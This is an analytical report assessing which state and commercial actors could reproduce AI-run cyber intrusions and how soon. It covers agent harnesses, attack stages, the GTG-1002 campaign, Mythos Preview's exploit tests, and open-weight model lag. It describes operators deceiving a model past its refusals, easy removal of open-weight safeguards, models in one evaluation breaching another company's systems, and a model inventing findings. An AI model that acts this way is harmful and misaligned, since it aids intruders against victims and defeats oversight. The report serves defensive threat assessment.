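# Which States and Companies Could Reproduce Advanced AI-Run Attacks, and How Soon

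## Agentic attacks and the actors who might copy them

An agentic attack is a computer intrusion in which an AI system plans and carries out many of the steps itself, with people deciding only at some points. Such attacks are recent. Until 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recount, hackers used language models mostly as assistants, for better phishing messages, quicker malicious code, translation and research on targets. Since then AI systems have taken over much of the hands-on work, and the strongest of them came first from a few American companies. Governments would like to know which other threat actors can do the same, by what route and how soon. (A threat actor is any person, group, company or state that carries out or prepares harmful operations.)

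Part of the difficulty is that "replicate" can refer to at least three different achievements. Telling them apart requires some background on how these attacks work and who might carry them out.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact another computer. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. A program gives the model the current state of the task, checks its output for a tool request, runs the tool, returns the result and repeats until the task is complete. The tools can be ordinary ones, such as a file editor, a command line or a program that runs tests. Someone who wants a bug fixed states the goal once, and the agent may read, change and test the code dozens of times before it stops. The same loop works equally well for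 an intruder. The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) ran on Claude Code, the company's own commercial coding agent.

The harness, which some writers call the "scaffold", is the software around the model. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), it needs four parts: a loop, tools, a way to select what the model reads, and control. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it can't inspect or change anything beyond its own text. The harness must select what the model reads because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and performance suffers if the results of earlier steps pile up. Control consists of limits and independent checks, without which nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. A harness need not come with a model.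 Artex, a hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released for cyberdefence in the summer of 2026, has no model of its own and uses outside ones, according to an FBI advisory cited in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

How much a harness (the software around a model) matters depends on the model. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one model in different harnesses on the same 33 security exercises. The best single harness solved 15, and a group of harnesses that exchanged findings solved 19. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and an actor with a second-rate model can make up some of the difference by building a better harness. That advantage may not last. *Cochise* (2026), on automated security testing, describes researchers replacing complex harnesses with simpler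 ones as models improved, while earlier work had found that added structure helped smaller models. A harness may also achieve less with a different model, because developers now train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) with particular harnesses, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the intruder finds out what machines and people the target has and which might offer a way in. The intruder then looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or a careless setting, and exploits it to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Once inside, the intruder collects credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) and uses them to move from the first machine to others, which is called lateral movement. The intruder then searches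 the data for anything valuable and copies it out, or exfiltrates it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, lists all of these stages in its entry on the 2025 campaign. Some intruders also keep a hidden way back in, and some want to destroy systems rather than steal from them.

Skill at one stage of an attack is weak evidence that an AI agent can complete all of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most evaluations test isolated skills. If an attack has seven independent stages and an agent has a 90% chance of passing each in a single try, it will complete the attack slightly less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Agents can try again, but each failure gives the defender another chance to notice. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still could not reliably carry out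 such long sequences. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by July the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step attack on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network, in six or seven of ten attempts, after testers had switched off the models' outer safeguards.

### Closed and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, trillions of them in some recent models, that training adjusts and that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through a service, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly tell foreign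 users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody.

Developers cannot cut off access to an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone can download, run and modify it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these models from open-source software, because developers who release weights usually keep back the training data and code. A state or company that downloads the weights therefore gets a finished model without the means to make the next one.

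Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because copies multiply. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but a determined actor can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. The developer also cannot force later repairs onto copies already in circulation. Some safeguards depend on the provider monitoring use, which it cannot do when users run the model on their own machines. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, noted this loss of oversight in its report on open weights. Training also builds refusals into the weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

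There is still a serious case for releasing model weights. Researchers can examine the model, poorer countries can build on work they could never have paid for, and hospitals or banks can keep their data in-house. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists tampering far better than protections added after training. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. The date of an open release matters more to a threat assessment than the date of a product launch, because once the weights are out, any actor with enough computing power can have at least that much ability, and no later policy can take it away.

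### Grading the attackers

Besides their models, actors differ in the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for these differences in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how developers might protect weights from theft. The scale has five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5, and each includes everything the tiers below it can do. The table condenses the definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

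| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
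| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The tiers grade operations, so one state can appear in several of them. The leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Operations in the two highest tiers are assumed to have not only more money and staff but also state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

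RAND acknowledges that reducing funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access to one scale is a simplification. OC3, for example, groups a disgruntled employee with a criminal syndicate because defending against either costs about the same. Agentic attacks make the scale harder to apply, because its definitions count people. If agents did nine-tenths of the labour in an operation, ten people could do the work of a hundred, which is the whole difference in headcount between OC3 and OC4. Those ten would still lack the legal cover and infrastructure of an OC4 group, and the remaining tenth of the work might well be the hardest. Even so, groups in the middle of the scale would probably gain most. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concludes, from the security firm CrowdStrike's assessments, that the largest benefit goes to groups with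 enough skill to check an AI system's output but, until now, too few resources to work at speed and scale.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts commonly divide a threat into capability, intent and opportunity: whether an actor is able to attack, whether it wants to, and whether the target offers a way in. RAND uses nearly the same division when it scores how feasible each method of theft is for each tier. A score estimates the chance that the weakness exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. Written out, this is

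P(success) = P(opportunity) × P(capability, given opportunity) × P(intent, given both).

The threat to a target is the product of the attacker's ability, the attacker's motive and the target's vulnerability, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A state with all the technical ability it needs may still pose little threat to a particular target, because it has no reason to attack or because the target has repaired its systems.

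AI affects capability most directly, but it also affects the other factors. Cheaper attempts can make a marginal target worth attacking. They also lead to more attempts, and RAND warns that its scores apply to a single operation, so the chance of at least one success rises with the number tried. If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of success against each of thirty targets, the chance of at least one success is about 79 per cent.

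Dividing a threat into capability, opportunity and intent works better for human attackers than for software. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The models had the capability and the opportunity, but nobody at OpenAI had set out to attack Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the event to people's failure to contain the models rather than to any purpose of the models' own, which seems the more useful reading. An actor with a capable agent can therefore be dangerous without any hostile plan, but an assessment of who could copy a deliberate attack still has to treat intent separately.

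### What "could replicate" means

An actor might have *a model of equal ability*, which does as well as the original on the same tests in a comparable harness. It might be able to run *an equal operation* against real organisations, with similar reach, automation and secrecy. Or it might be able to do *equal harm*, stealing or disrupting as much by whatever means. An actor could reach each of these at a different time.

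Attackers can run an AI-assisted operation without first building their own model, and can do considerable harm without automating most of the work. The intruders of 2025 used a commercial service. With much less automation, a single operator breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, according to CSIS. The operator had help from Claude Code and ChatGPT but directed every stage personally. Constantin reports that Artex typically relies on known flaws that the target has not patched, and an attack of that sort may not need the best model available. Even if it gets in, it may fall short as an operation. Joe Lin, who runs an American offensive cyber firm, told Nextgov/FCW that the speed of such attacks comes at the expense of stealth and depth.

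An actor may also obtain an equal model only after defenders have used the original to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Equal harm would then come later than the model, if it came at all.

Before asking how soon an actor could reproduce an attack, we need to specify the attack, the actor, how the actor would get a model, and which of the three results counts as a match. The answer should be a date with a probability. "Could" refers to ability, not to whether the actor will choose to attack. Public reports give only the latest date by which somebody had the ability. RAND observes that most advanced state intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

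The public record so far is short. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In September 2026 GLM-5.3, a model of comparable ability, became available for anyone to download. On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for AI-assisted breaches of government networks, including systems that the CIA and FBI use. The Chinese Embassy in Washington made no immediate comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing denies allegations of this kind.

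## Choosing the attack to be reproduced

How soon an actor could reproduce an AI-run attack depends on which attack the analyst chooses as the reference. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the test results could support either a yes or a no on whether open-weight models could run an advanced attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network with weak defences, where it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also asked it to build attacks on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. It gained full control through none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models did so through about twenty on average.

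Three levels of attack cover most of the public evidence. (An exploit is the code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

| Level | What the AI system does | Reference | What would count as reproducing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised campaign | Carries out most steps against real organisations, using known weaknesses, while people direct and check it | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Break-ins at a few of many targets, with an AI system doing most of the hands-on work |
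| 2. Unaided intrusion | Completes every stage of an attack on one weakly defended network, with no help after the start | Claude Mythos Preview in British government tests, April 2026 | Repeated completion of a comparable network without help |
| 3. New exploits | Finds flaws that nobody knew about and builds working exploits for them | Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, April 2026 | Reliable exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software, with its defences switched on |

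The levels rank attacks by technical difficulty, and a harder attack does not necessarily do more harm. GTG-1002 got into real companies and government agencies, whereas the reference cases for levels 2 and 3 are tests that harmed nobody.

### Level 1: a supervised campaign against known weaknesses

The operators of GTG-1002 aimed at about 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing the campaign and closing accounts. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified at a congressional hearing that December that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Graham said most of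 the attempted intrusions failed but a handful succeeded.

The group had built a harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness divided the work into small tasks for several copies of the model, which used common open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators also had to deceive the model about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse to help with attacks. The model mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. A person then had to approve before it exploited those weaknesses, and people also decided whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the company's full report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator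 spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the figure as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later. Graham compared the result to a ten-person team under one human manager.

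The 80 to 90 per cent figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the harness was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human labour. The operators also had to check whatever the model claimed, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic also found signs that the operators handed their access to other teams for longer operations, and the figure doesn't cover those teams' work either.

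Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, citing the infrastructure the group used to hide its access, its choice of targets, and working hours that followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that the company could not disclose. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* uses the more cautious wording "likely China nexus". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry told The New York Times that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

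Outside analysts complained mostly about the evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that defenders therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, but this leaves everyone else relying on the company's word. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools would have done as well. Klein himself described the operation modestly, as "not fully automatic".

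Other critics doubted the whole account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would suppress open models. That charge about motive has little bearing on whether the campaign took place. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes a more testable objection from Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

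Later evidence weakens Tentler's objection. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case that the security firm OALABS reconstructed from a hacker's working files. One person of limited skill had used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker's prompts were often vague, and the model supplied much of the missing plan and technique. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The case for level 1 therefore no longer rests on Anthropic's account alone, although the figure of 80 to 90 per cent still does.

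The attack's lack of novelty, which some have raised as an objection, makes it easier to copy. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Graham largely agreed, telling Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods. A copy needs ordinary tools, people who can build a harness, and a model that can use both, and it shouldn't have to succeed more often than the original did. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, so defenders could have closed many of the openings without AI.

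Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would run its operation on an American service that was likely to notice. She guessed that the group wanted publicity. A simpler explanation is that it wanted the best coding agent available and could tolerate losing the accounts. Under either explanation, the campaign is evidence that the group could build and run a harness, but not that it had a comparable model of its own.

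### Level 2: an unaided intrusion into a weakly defended network

Level 2 removes the human approvals. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had yet completed a realistic simulated attack on a company network, although the best had passed the halfway point.

Claude Mythos Preview did so the following month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the test. The model had to work through 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". The institute estimates that the task would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

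People set the model's goal, connected it to the network and paid for up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, but nobody helped it once an attempt had begun. A real attacker would also have to choose a victim and gain initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders or defensive tools and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The lack of a penalty matters because the National Cyber Security Centre had found the models of early 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. Because of these limits, the AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

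A claim to have matched level 2 needs to include a success rate, not just a single success. If attempts are independent, an actor whose model succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). At three in ten, seven attempts are enough. On an undefended range the extra attempts only cost money, but on a monitored network each failure may alert the defender. Ten attempts are also too few to measure such rates well, because a model with a true rate of two in ten could easily succeed once or three times. The average number of completed steps is therefore a useful second measure.

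The reference model needs a version as well as a name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an American research group, distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came very close to the early version, which helps explain why some observers thought it had caught up. The versions also differ on level 2 tasks. In the evaluation described above, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, built around industrial control systems. The institute later reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts and that no other model completed it.

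### Level 3: finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed when someone uses it. Good zero-days have been scarce because finding them takes rare skill, and turning them into reliable exploits takes even more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do both. The test used a simple harness that ran many copies of the model on isolated machines, each with a short request to find a flaw in a given program.

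Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest flaw the researchers describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found it in one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server, with no human involvement after the initial request. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

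The comparison with the previous model is the best evidence of a jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, however, the test copied one component of Firefox without the sandbox and other outer defences an attacker would have to get past. Carlini and colleagues say the other exploits they discuss worked against fully protected systems.

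The model also failed at some of the hardest tasks. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. It did build exploits that require an ordinary account on the machine. It could not produce a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, either.

People still chose the programs, built the harness and checked the results. For some of the browser exploits, the researchers worked with the model to turn an automatically generated first version into a more serious attack. Checking the results took a lot of work because the model had reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical. Professional reviewers examined 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. At publication, developers had fully patched fewer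 than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld most details and outsiders could check only a small sample.

Several achievements look like level 3 but fall short of it. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a proof of concept shows only that an attacker can reach a flaw, not that anyone could use it to do harm. Exploiting a published flaw is harder, but the attacker doesn't have to find the flaw first. In a test on 898 known flaws, with a two-hour limit and some of the software's defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Reliability also matters, because an attacker may get only one try. For one browser flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits had depended on chance.

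Epoch AI examined the two halves of level 3 separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. On that trend, a model would have reached the same score around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the full interval. The seven-month lead is relative to the trend, so rivals were not necessarily all seven months behind.

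Epoch AI's verdict on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had jumped at the same time, partly through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's result is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw that somebody has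 already found is easier than searching a whole program for it. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

Estimates of when actors could reach level 3 should therefore focus on exploit development. Many actors may already be able to find flaws with cheaper models and enough computing power, but far fewer could turn those flaws into dependable exploits without experts.

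### Evidence for one level used to date another

Commentators often show that one kind of attack has spread and then use that to estimate when a harder kind will. Uren's June 2026 article is a clear example, even though its evidence is good. Uren argues that a locally run open-weight model could now do what the hacker in the OALABS case did with closed models. That is a reasonable claim about level 1, but the headline calls the debate about Mythos moot, and that debate was about level 3. Uren concedes in the text that the open model Kimi 2.5 was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns.

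The headline's forecast soon looked closer to coming true, as the comparable open-weight model GLM-5.3 appeared in September. The forecast may have been sound, but the spread of routine hacking could not have established it. In May, Cheng and colleagues had made a more precise forecast, based on tests of exploit-building, that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months.

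The same substitution can inflate a warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in March 2026 before Mythos Preview came out, cites GTG-1002 as the precedent for a model that could penetrate sophisticated systems. In GTG-1002, one operator supervised many ordinary intrusions at once, but the attack did not show that a model could defeat good defences. The article also describes agents hacking roughly 30 targets, although most of those attempts failed.

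Errors in the other direction may be more dangerous, because they give false reassurance. Kimi K3 completed a level 2 attack in the same round of tests in which it gained full control on none of the 41 exploit tasks. An analyst who knew only the exploit result might conclude that the model's users posed little threat. The breaches of American government networks reported in December 2026 also need careful interpretation, because Artex, the tool connected with them, mostly exploits known flaws. Its use is good evidence that somebody can mount a level 1 campaign against important targets, but weak evidence about who can produce new exploits.

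## Measuring how many months other models are behind

Analysts express the distance between two models as a lag: the number of months between a leading model reaching some level of ability and another model reaching it. To find it, a tester runs the follower on a set of tasks, looks for the earliest leading model that did equally well on them, and subtracts one release date from the other. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its hacking ability about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was four months. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.)

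To measure how far behind a model is, testers have to compare it with the earliest model that was equally capable. Developers keep releasing cheaper, weaker models, and a tester who matched GLM-5.2 with one of those might find no lag. CAISI therefore counts a model as part of the frontier only if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. Leading models also improve in jumps, so a follower's capability often falls between those of two leading models, and the measured lag depends on which one the tester picks. A score of zero can't be used to measure lag, because it matches every model that ever failed the test.

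### One scale for many tests

To look up an equal score, a tester needs a single number for each model, but models take different tests. CAISI gets its number from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to compare students and exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

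A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then sets the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, which is a chance of about 91 per cent. On a task that the weaker model has a 1 per cent chance of solving, the same 400 points raise the chance to only about 9 per cent.

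The formula gives each model a single ability score, although a model can be better at one kind of hacking than another. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on contest puzzles (70.5 per cent against 65.6) but much lower on building exploits (40.7 against 57.2). Both models date from April 2026, so a model that later matched either one would have about the same lag. For models released further apart, the mix of tests could change the measured lag by months.

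### What the tests measure

Most published lags rest on short skill tests, a long simulated attack, or a benchmark for building exploits. The short tests come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

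| Level | Experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

For the long attack, AISI uses "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that Mythos Preview completed in April. The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections. The steps form a chain, so testers can compare models by how far they get, even when no model finishes.

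Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the third test, ExploitBench, from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, so ExploitBench covers only the second half of a level 3 attack. A model can also get a respectable score without completing an exploit.

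### The lag up to July 2026

In AISI's internal tests, the open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models. By mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

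The higher figure comes from The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a stall may mean that the model lacked a particular skill or that it lost track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking. The four-to-seven-month gap therefore describes the best open-weight model, and an attacker who chose a different one could be further behind.

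A study that measured tasks by how long they take people reached a similar answer. According to 4o4-ai, which relays a summary by newsletter writer Jack Clark, the researchers combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The best models completed half of the tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, was 5.7 months behind them.

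How far a model lags in general ability is a poor measure of how far it lags in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

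On the same range, Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. Kimi K3 falls between them, which puts it three to five months behind. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, which suggests the gap is closer to three months, since Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range only three months earlier. By July, four publicly released closed models had also finished it.

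Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution, the last milestone, on any of the 41 flaws. This result can't tell us how many months behind it is, because many older models had failed too. It shows only that Kimi K3 in July had not reached the level of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the flaws that month, over two versions of the test.

### GLM-5.3

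Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model in controlled environments specifically to find flaws, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

Z.ai's own scores already showed that its lag varied by test. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compare the scores of its GLM-5.3 with those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. It was far behind on ExploitBench, which matters more for level 3, with 54.4 against 78.0.

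In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. If both models made 410 independent attempts, their success rates were 12.2 and 13.7 per cent. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within the margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the test does not show which model is better.

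Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its researchers contrast the Chinese model's weak safeguards with Claude's stronger ones. Finding that a rival model is capable and poorly guarded also supports Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. But a company gains little by admitting that a free model nearly equals its own restricted one. The result deserves some weight, and more where other testers agree.

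Evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models, but they agree less about how close it comes to Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own ExploitBench results on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. GLM-5.3 scored 52 per cent, close to the 57 per cent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. But it achieved code execution on only 7 of the 41 flaws, about a third of Mythos Preview's total. The comparison is a little unfair to GLM-5.3, which had one attempt at each flaw, while Mythos Preview's total combined two versions of the test. Even so, the average score probably makes GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it was, because the milestones it missed were mostly the last and hardest.

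The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, coordinate dependent steps and recover from failure. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The gain on long attacks is notable because Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the previous version strongest on short, self-contained tasks. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

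Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it would be eight months behind, counting to the August announcement. But Irregular did not equate the two, and the progression continued through models released in 2026, so eight months is better read as an upper limit.

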